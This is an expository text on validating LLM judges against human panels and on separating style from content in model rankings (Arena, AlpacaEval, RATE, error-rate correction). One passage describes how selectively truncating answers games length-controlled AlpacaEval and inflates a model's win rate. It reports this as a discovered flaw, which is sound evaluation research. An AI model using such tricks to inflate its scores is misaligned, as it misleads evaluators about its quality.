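Developers usually test an LLM judge by checking how well it agrees with people, and the translation study left open whether the result depends on which people they ask. Narayanan (2026) examined this in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, using SummEval, the collection of news summaries that Xiao and colleagues analysed with the multitrait-multimethod matrix. SummEval keeps the scores of five crowdworkers separate from those of three experts. Both panels rated 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from the same 100 articles, on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

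Narayanan had versions of the language model Qwen2.5 score the same summaries. The table gives the correlations for the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
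| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

This judge would seem fairly good to a developer who validated it against the experts, but useless to one who used the crowd. As the judge grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did.

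The natural suspicion is that the crowdworkers clicked at random, but the last column rules this out. Two crowdworkers' scores for coherence correlated at about 0.49. A standard formula, due to Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of the average of k raters whose scores correlate at r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For five crowdworkers, this gives a reliability of 5 × 0.49 / (1 + 4 × 0.49) = 0.83. The three experts' average has a reliability of 0.79. Noise therefore can't explain the low correlations. Another measure could correlate with the crowd's average at up to √0.83 = 0.91. Correcting the judge's correlation of 0.030 for noise raises it to 0.033.

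### What were the crowdworkers rating?

To find out what the crowd's scores reflected, Narayanan calculated how much of their variation came from differences between the systems. The statistic is called eta squared:

η² = variation between the systems' average scores / total variation

η² would be 0 if every system had the same average score, and 1 if scores differed between systems but not among summaries from the same system. Narayanan also calculated η² with summaries grouped by article. Even random scores produce small differences between group averages, so the table includes the η² expected by chance.

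| Scores from | Explained by system | Explained by article |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Crowd | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| 32B judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |

The crowd's scores didn't distinguish between the 16 systems at all, so a developer who used them to pick the best one would in effect have picked at random. The scores' high reliability would not have revealed the problem.

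Two other explanations also failed. The crowd's scores barely correlated with summary length (−0.01 to 0.09), so crowdworkers weren't simply rewarding long summaries. The judge's scores did depend on length, but removing that effect only lowered the judge's average η² from 0.395 to 0.369. Crowdworkers also showed a mild halo effect, meaning that one overall impression influenced all four of their scores. But if that were the main problem, their overall impression should still have matched the experts', and the two correlated at only 0.07.

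The crowdworkers mostly agreed about individual summaries, for reasons unrelated to the system that wrote them, their length, or the experts' or the judge's view of them. About 83% of the variation in the crowd's average scores was consistent between raters, and differences between articles account for at most 16%. Narayanan's conclusion that crowdworkers responded to something all the summaries of an article share therefore explains only a small part of their agreement.

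That is strange enough to suggest a clerical error. If the crowd's scores had been attached to the wrong summaries of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and the differences between articles would remain, but the differences between systems would disappear. There is no direct evidence for this. SummEval also found almost no correlation between the two panels, so the mix-up would have to have originated there. Narayanan's checks on the data would miss this kind of error because they compare agreement within each panel with published figures, and the error wouldn't change that agreement.

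Narayanan emphasises that the study doesn't show either panel to be right. SummEval screened the crowdworkers and paid them an average of $12 an hour. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts scored the summaries twice, and the second time they could see one another's earlier scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. The crowd's agreement was 0.49, so choosing a panel by agreement after the first round would have favoured the crowd.

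There is some reason to trust the experts more. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, reproduce an article in which Paul Merson, a football columnist, mocks the Tottenham midfielder Andros Townsend for coming on seven minutes before the end of a goalless draw. One system's summary has Merson coming on instead and garbles a sentence about someone scoring in the 89th minute. All three experts gave it 1 out of 5 for consistency. Anyone can confirm that they were right by comparing the summary with the article, though one example can't validate a panel.

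Haldar and colleagues also find that the crowd barely distinguished between the four qualities. The average alpha between two different qualities was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. The two language models they used as judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, distinguished between the qualities about as clearly as the experts did, though they grouped them differently. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the judges' alpha with the experts was between 0.47 and 0.65, while the crowd's was 0.02, −0.35 and 0.06 respectively.

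Fluency seems to be an exception, with negative alphas for the crowd (−0.39) and both judges (−0.38 and −0.19). The experts gave 86% of summaries full marks for fluency, while the judges usually scored them lower, perhaps because their instructions penalised capitalisation errors and the summaries are all in lower case. Alpha counts such differences in level as disagreement, so it can be negative even when the judges tend to prefer the same summaries as the experts. When Haldar and colleagues compared only the order of the scores, both judges agreed modestly with the experts (0.25 and 0.30).

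Even experts agree only weakly on some qualities, which limits how closely any judge can be expected to match them. When Haldar and colleagues compared each expert with the median of the other two, the average alpha was 0.75 for consistency but only 0.42 for relevance. The judges scored slightly above 0.42 on relevance, but they were compared with the median of all three experts, which is steadier than a median of two and therefore easier to predict.

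### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Reviewers can check a summary or translation against the original text. Much of what people ask language models has no such reference, and experts may disagree about what a good answer is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with answers about mental health. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

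The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is considered poor. Across the qualities rated, the ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 for "boundaries" (being clear about the limits of an AI) to 0.30 for active listening, with correctness at 0.20.

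Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the reliability of the correctness ratings to 0.43. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent, would take about 12 psychiatrists like these for correctness and about 32 for boundaries. Few evaluators could afford that many at medical specialists' hourly rates.

These figures may exaggerate the disagreement a little. The ICC is low when raters disagree, but also when the answers are about equally good. The psychiatrists' scores were typically about half a point from their average, which doesn't seem large on a five-point scale.

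The expert reviewers disagreed most about some of the most dangerous cases. The average deviation was 0.60 for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but in the paper's own figures it was very slightly higher for hallucinations.

In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their scores. One looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and was lenient with answers that passed. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not try again. A third emphasised culture and circumstances that an AI can't know about, so wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries. The first psychiatrist gave boundary scores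 from 3 to 5, and was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues argue that training the experts further wouldn't resolve such differences, because one expert would have to give up a defensible view of good care. One psychiatrist said that there is no objective test for a good response. Averaging the experts' scores gives a number that reflects none of their views.

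This seems right about the values but too pessimistic about the measurement. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether an answer should state that it comes from an AI, but they would surely have agreed about whether it did. An evaluator could ask experts the factual question and let the developer decide, openly, how much the disclaimer matters. The study also can't show how much of the disagreement was principled. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent each one's scoring was. Each outlook was also represented by only one psychiatrist, which makes it hard to tell a professional philosophy from a personal habit.

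The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every quality but treats one psychiatrist's high harm scores as a sign of greater concern. If 5 is the best score, that psychiatrist considered the answers less harmful than the other two did, and the scores contradict the account of a consistently strict reviewer.

A consistent difference in strictness between experts matters less when comparing two versions of a model, because each expert can score both, as the translators did. The difference would matter if the new version changed what the experts disagreed about. If it added a disclaimer to every answer, for example, the third psychiatrist would see a great improvement and the first might see none, so the result would depend on which of them the company had hired.

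### Agreement about empathy

How much experts agree also depends on how vague the question is. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and LLM judges on 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions drawn from four existing or new sets of criteria. The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement.

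Pairs of experts had a median kappa of 0.58 across the 21 questions. They agreed well on questions they could answer by pointing to specific words, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's experiences (0.76). They agreed much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29).

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, had a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.33 for the crowd. This doesn't quite show that the judge matches an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of three experts but compared the experts with one another in pairs. The judge was also much weaker at rating whether the supporter dismissed the other person's feelings. Its kappa there was only 0.17, while the experts' kappas with one another ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. A developer relying on the judge could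 easily miss dismissive replies, which are the most likely to hurt someone.

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different. The experts found this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the other three thought it validated the person's feelings, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

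The crowd may have judged some aspects of the conversations better than the experts did. For some of the conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine questions where this comparison was possible, the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Several of these questions asked raters to predict whether the person would feel understood or cared for, which the person is surely better placed to judge. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the people seeking support may both have given generous scores out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if the crowd had no real insight.

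The experts in this study were fairly reliable, but they weren't good at predicting feelings. They might still be better at recognising supportive techniques that help in the long run. An evaluator needs to decide which of these abilities matters before hiring anyone.

### Marking medical exam answers

Experts agree much more when the question is narrow and has a known answer. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions from Polish medical exams into open ones and had four models answer them. Six medical experts, who could see the official answers, judged whether each model's answer was correct. On 15 control items that all six marked, five of them agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92. This figure excludes the sixth expert, whose verdicts on these items were out of line with the others', so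 it somewhat overstates agreement.

An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with the experts with a kappa of only 0.65. The experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers, and the judge accepted 270. These totals and the kappa imply that the judge accepted about 83 of the 523 answers that the experts rejected, a false acceptance rate of about 16% if the experts were right. It also rejected about 33 of the answers that the experts accepted.

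To find out why such disagreements occurred, a senior physician examined 71 cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven LLM judges. Some answers had more than one of the features in the table.

| Feature of the answer | Cases | Expert accepted | Expert rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in material that the question didn't require | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Reasonable answer to a different reading of the question | 20 | 19 | 1 |
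| Less detail than the official answer | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Medical term that doesn't exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Misspelt medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |

In each case all seven judges took the opposite view. They seem to have checked mainly whether the answer contained the official solution. They accepted answers that did, even when those answers went on to make a mistake, and tended to reject answers that didn't, even good answers to the question as worded. Like the two judges that scored riddles, they probably shared this bias because they all relied on the same answer key.

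Experts can also be too strict. A misspelt drug name may confuse a pharmacist, but a recognisable slip in an otherwise correct diagnosis is arguably a fault of presentation, and the experts usually rejected such answers outright. Some of these answers may have had other defects too, so the misspelling may not have been the only reason for rejection. The excluded expert also supplied 28 of the 71 cases, including 13 of the 20 about a different reading of the question. Without that expert, the other main patterns remain, as do all 14 answers with errors in unnecessary material. These 14 matter most here, because a longer and more impressive answer gives a model more chances to make errors that the answer key doesn't cover.

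### Can polish win over experts?

If a spelling mistake can put experts off a correct answer, good prose might also make them overrate a weak one. A recent study of academic peer review, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), comes close to testing this. It used 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays academics to review colleagues' drafts. The service's 134 human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the reviews they received as high or very high.

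Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed the same papers twice, once under the guidelines given to the human reviewers and once with a specially written prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews. According to King and Worthington, it ranked the AI's review higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area of reviewing.

Former editors of major journals also compared some of the reviews without knowing who had written them. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they too preferred the AI's reviews in the large majority of cases. *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (新智元, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that three editors preferred the AI's review in 26 of 30 choices. If the choices were independent, the true preference rate would probably be between 70%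 and 95%, but three editors are too few to represent editors in general.

King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the AI judge gave higher scores just for AI prose. They also checked the claims in each review against the paper being reviewed. The AI's reviews contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. These results are the best evidence that the improvement was partly in substance, because the accuracy of a claim doesn't depend on how well it is written.

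The design can show that the AI's reviews were more accurate, but not how much of the editors' preference came from accuracy. The rewriting tested only the AI judge, so the editors may have been responding to a clearer layout or a more courteous tone. A review with few errors may also make only safe, obvious points and miss a fatal flaw in the paper. King and Worthington could measure the effect of style by having the editors compare each human review with its own rewritten version, after checking that the rewriting kept every criticism.

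Other comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria, again without knowing which reviews were AI-generated. The studies used different models and human reviewers, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

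Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the Harvard study a limited demonstration that AI can do the reviewers' job of improving papers, but thinks an accountable editor is still needed to decide what to publish. Even the limited claim about improving papers goes slightly beyond the evidence, because King and Worthington didn't measure whether the papers were better after revision. A review's polish would have less influence on that outcome, especially if the people judging the revised papers never saw the reviews.

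## How can a measured gain be split into style and content?

Evaluators have three main ways to estimate how much of a higher rating comes from style. They can measure features such as length and subtract their usual effect on ratings. They can rewrite both versions' answers in the same style, much as King and Worthington did with peer reviews, and grade them again. Or they can ask experts to label a sample of answers as good or bad, calculate how often the grader is wrong about each version, and correct the grader's ratings accordingly.

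### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Chatbot Arena, the voting website now called Arena, began adjusting its rankings for style in August 2024. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024), written by the researchers who ran the site, sets out to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, a − b. LMSYS added a term for each style feature:

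P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. A logistic regression finds the ratings and weights that best fit the votes. The new ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

The four features are length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02). It then puts all the features on a common scale.

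The subtraction uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Suppose a new version wins 60% of its comparisons with the old one. Its odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and its log-odds are 0.405. If the extra length of its answers usually adds 0.25 to the log-odds, subtracting that leaves 0.155, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. Style would therefore account for about six of the ten percentage points above 50%.

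A style term of 0.25 is realistic. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When it left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. A feature's weight can thus include the effect of another feature that the regression omits.

The table shows how the adjustment changed some models' positions in the overall ranking, where models can share a rank.

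| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When LMSYS controlled for style, four models that had shared sixth place ranged from 4th to 18th. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to joint first and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. LMSYS also describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but it stayed 6th overall and moved only from 4th to 3rd on the harder prompts.

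LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. On reasoning questions, answers that set out each step are longer and may also be right more often. If voters prefer them for being right, the regression still attributes part of that preference to length. LMSYS said it planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

### Tone, emojis and current practice

In April 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each model's answers on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both emotional in style, fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. But the weights for tone were small, from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji count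 made almost no difference (−0.004).

Simple win rates make tone look much more powerful. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these figures also reflect every other difference between the answers. In LMArena's own example of a negative tone, a model scolds the user for a redundant phrase, then calculates that a girl with three brothers, who each have two sisters, has seven sisters instead of one. A voter who rejected this answer may have objected more to the wrong number than to the tone. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who had asked for insults, as in "Roast me".

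Arena still uses style terms and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without them. This is sensible because readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment. The right adjustment also varies with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model as the default for its search ranking in August 2025, after noticing that style affected search votes differently.

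Evaluators can use the same technique for biases unrelated to writing. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias.

### AlpacaEval and SEAL Showdown

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied a similar regression to an LLM judge. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The regression predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difficulty of the instruction and a length term:

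φ × tanh((length of answer − length of baseline answer) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is a weight fitted separately for each model. The tanh function levels off, so the difference between a long answer and a very long one has little effect. Setting the term to zero gives the win rate that the regression predicts for answers of equal length.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be concise or to answer in as much detail as possible.

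| Model and instruction | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no instruction | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1, no instruction | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude 2.1, detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The correction removed nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from writing more, but only part of its loss from writing less. Some of the remaining loss may be deserved, since a model told to be concise can leave out things readers need.

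The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's and Arena's rankings of 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking had no style control at the time, so the higher correlation suggests that the judge's scores had favored length more than human votes did, but not that the corrected score measures content alone.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to manipulate the regression's results. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. This correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length weights reduced it to 12.2%, still over three times the uncorrected figure. A model whose answers are short because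 it lacks knowledge could get an inflated score in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes by users of a chat application, who compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. When Scale AI's regression controlled for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st.

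Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. That association may be justified, because some models take longer when they work through a problem before answering, and the "thinking" versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone dropped the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, but the control probably removed some of the benefit of thinking along with any irrational preference for slower answers.

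### Rewriting both versions' answers

Regression can adjust only for measured features, and persuasive prose has many that are hard to count. Rewriting the answers can change all of these features at once. A separate language model rewrites every answer from both versions in the same plain style, with instructions to keep every claim, piece of evidence and expression of confidence. Graders then compare the rewritten answers. If the new version wins 60% of the original comparisons but only 52% of the rewritten ones, most of its lead seems to have come from presentation.

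This conclusion depends on the rewriting not changing the content. When rewriting the vitamin C answers, a model might drop the exception for marathon runners or turn "probably doesn't" into "doesn't". It might also correct the polished answer's false claim that vitamin C halves the number of colds. Corrections are a serious problem because they help the less accurate version more. A new version that made fewer mistakes could lose its lead because the rewriter had fixed the old version's.

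Evaluators can check for such damage in several ways.

- They can extract the claims from each answer before and after rewriting, using the same kind of software that checks facts. An original claim with no match in the rewrite is an omission, and a rewritten claim with no match in the original is an addition.
- They can compare the stated confidence of each matched pair of claims.
- They can plant errors in some of the original answers and count how many survive.
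- They can include pairs in which one answer is clearly more accurate, and confirm that graders still prefer it after the rewriting.

People should also read a sample of the restyled answers, as Ji and colleagues' annotators did with restyled research ideas. They found that restyling had changed the substance of roughly one idea in 14. A similar rate among answers may not matter when the versions differ greatly, but it could easily hide or create a difference of two or three points.

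Rewriting only the new version's answers in the old version's style saves money, but it can mislead. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows why. The paper studies reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. It aims to measure the causal effect of a single attribute, meaning how much the score would change if only that attribute changed.

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. A review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

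Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, so that it began with "It" again. This version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so comparing them gave the right answer of zero. In general, if R(y) is the score of text y, the estimated effect for texts that start out with the attribute is the average of

R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite)

The sign is reversed for texts that start out without it. As the researchers added more typos to reviews that began with a vowel, the estimates from single rewrites and from directly comparing the two groups of reviews became less accurate, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

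Double rewriting also gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length on several leading reward models than simply comparing long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of simple comparisons, because longer answers differ in other ways too. Arena's weight for length could be too high for the same reason, but the evidence is indirect because the study didn't test human voters and Arena's regression already adjusts for differences between models.

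The method provably works under two assumptions. The rewriter's accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o has to be as likely to fix typos when adding a vowel as when removing one. These changes must also affect the score by the same amount regardless of the rest of the text. Reber and colleagues add that there is no objective standard for a good rewrite, so someone has to read the rewrites and judge them.

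The same reasoning supports rewriting both versions' answers. The rewriter's habits then appear in both sets of answers and tend to cancel out, as long as it treats the two versions alike. A rewriter that corrects errors doesn't treat them alike, because one version usually has more errors to correct.

### Correcting the grader's error rates

The error-rate correction avoids both the list of style features and the risks of rewriting, but it requires experts. A grader, usually an LLM judge, passes or fails every answer. Experts label a random sample of the same answers as good or bad, which gives two rates:

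- *sensitivity*: the share of good answers that the grader passes
- *specificity*: the share of bad answers that the grader fails.

The false acceptance rate is 1 − specificity. The grader passes some good answers and some bad ones, so

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the true share of good answers:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

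Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the old and new versions each answer 300 questions, and 200 of each version's answers (66.7%) are good. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.9, so it passes 180 good answers from each. It also passes 30 of the old version's 100 bad answers. The new version's bad answers are more polished, and the grader passes 40 of them. The observed pass rate rises from 210/300 to 220/300 although the share of good answers hasn't changed.

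| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 40% |
| Observed pass rate | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Corrected with the version's own error rates | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 66.7% | 72.2% |

In the last row, the evaluator measures the error rates once and reuses them. The correction then increases a false gain from 3.3 points to 5.6, because the formula treats the ten extra passes as evidence of more good answers and scales the gain up to allow for the grader's supposed mistakes. Experts therefore need to label a sample from each version. Error rates do vary in practice. The LLM judges that scored riddles for Nguyen and colleagues, for example, were more lenient with some models than with others.

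If sensitivity stays the same, a little algebra splits the rise in the pass rate into two parts:

rise in pass rate = (sensitivity − old false acceptance rate) × real rise + new share of bad answers × rise in false acceptance rate

In the example, the real rise is zero and the second part is 1/3 × 10 = 3.3 points. If the share of good answers had instead risen by 6 points, to 72.7%, the first part would be 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points and the second would be 0.273 × 10 = 2.7 points. The pass rate would then rise by 6.3 points, which is close to the true figure only because the 2.7 points added by polish happen to offset the 2.4 points of real improvement that the grader missed.

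The correction is very sensitive to errors in the expert sample. If experts find 100 bad answers from the new version and the grader had passed 40 of them, the true false acceptance rate could plausibly be between 30% and 50%. The corrected share of good answers would then range from 72% down to 58%, even if everything else were known exactly. That range is much too wide to detect an improvement of a few points. The problem gets worse as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the grader passes good and bad answers equally often and the formula divides by zero.

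Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, uses the same two sources of data in a simpler way and also works for scores:

estimate = grader's average on all answers + average of (expert's score − grader's score) on the labelled sample

In the example, the grader passes 73.3% of the new version's answers. On a representative labelled sample, the experts' pass rate would be 6.7 percentage points lower than the grader's, so the corrected estimate is 66.7%. The sample must again come from the version being evaluated.

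How much this improves on using the expert labels alone depends on the grader. With 500 expert-labelled answers alone, the margin of error is about 4.1 points. Adding the example grader's verdicts on 10,000 other answers reduces it only to 4.0. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false acceptance rate of 10% would reduce it to 2.4, which is as precise as using about 1,400 expert labels alone.

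Both corrections assume the experts' labels are correct. If the experts also accept more bad answers when those answers are polished, the corrected gain will still include the effect of polish.

### When style is also content

The main objection to regression and rewriting is that some features are both style and content. The plain vitamin C answer would be shorter without its sentence about people under extreme physical strain, but the soldier leaving for the Arctic needs that sentence. A regression counts it as extra length and subtracts the average value of that many words, as it would for compliments of the same length. Because that average includes both useful and useless words, a version that uses its extra words well gets too little credit, and one that pads gets too much.

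Formatting can carry information too. Numbered first-aid steps show the reader what to do first, and a rewriter that turns them into a paragraph may lose the order.

Dubois and colleagues describe length as a "mediator", one of the routes by which a model's identity affects the judge's verdict. Their correction removes the effect of length, so it is a good way to find out what the judge would prefer if answers were equally long. But if answers improved by including more of what people needed, the correction is not a suitable way to measure that improvement. They acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

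Style control can also give a model too much credit. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's, and length control raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%. If some of those answers were short because they left out something important, the correction offset a penalty the model deserved. Corrections can have side effects too. Reber and colleagues examined a reward model that NCSOFT, a Korean company, had designed to reduce several biases, including a preference for length. They found that its length bias had fallen less than it first appeared, and that the model may have started to penalise complexity.

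Hedging is perhaps the hardest feature to classify, since a cautious phrase may express real uncertainty or only sound modest. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tries to tell the two apart. *Genuine* markers tie a claim to evidence or indicate how likely it is, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy." *Performed hesitancy* sounds uncertain without identifying what is uncertain or why. Examples are the remark that a question "admits no easy answers" and the claim that free will and determinism are compatible "from a certain perspective".

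Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative texts in English: 75 by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the human texts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The models wrote about questions taken from the experts' essays. The first two rows of the table give Bakhshi's averages, and the other rows are calculated from them.

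| Markers per 100 sentences | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Total | 34.0 | 24.0 | 35.6 |
| Genuine markers for each performed one | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The models hedged about as often as the experts, but twice as much of their hedging was empty. A regression that counted all hedges as one feature would show almost no difference between the models and the experts. If its results showed that voters disliked hedging, it would also raise an answer's adjusted score by the same amount for a useful "may" as for an empty remark about complexity.

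The order of the groups is different under Bakhshi's own ratio. It divides the number of genuine markers per sentence by one plus the number of performed markers per sentence, and averages 0.27 for experts, 0.22 for models and 0.17 for non-experts. The added one prevents division by zero, but it is so much larger than the marker counts that the ratio mostly reflects genuine markers. Bakhshi wrongly interprets any value below 1 as a sign that performed markers outnumber genuine ones, even though genuine markers were more common in all three groups.

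The models also used more rhetorical decoration. They averaged 7.1 three-part parallel phrases per text, compared with 3.7 for experts. Bakhshi combines the two tendencies in a score called form-meaning divergence:

rhetorical devices per sentence × performed markers per sentence / (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

The models averaged 0.017, non-experts 0.012 and experts 0.009. Twenty-four per cent of the models' texts ended by leaving the question open, compared with 8% of the non-experts' and under 3% of the experts'. Bakhshi suggests that these endings may be another stylistic habit, since models can easily pick up phrases such as "remains an open question".

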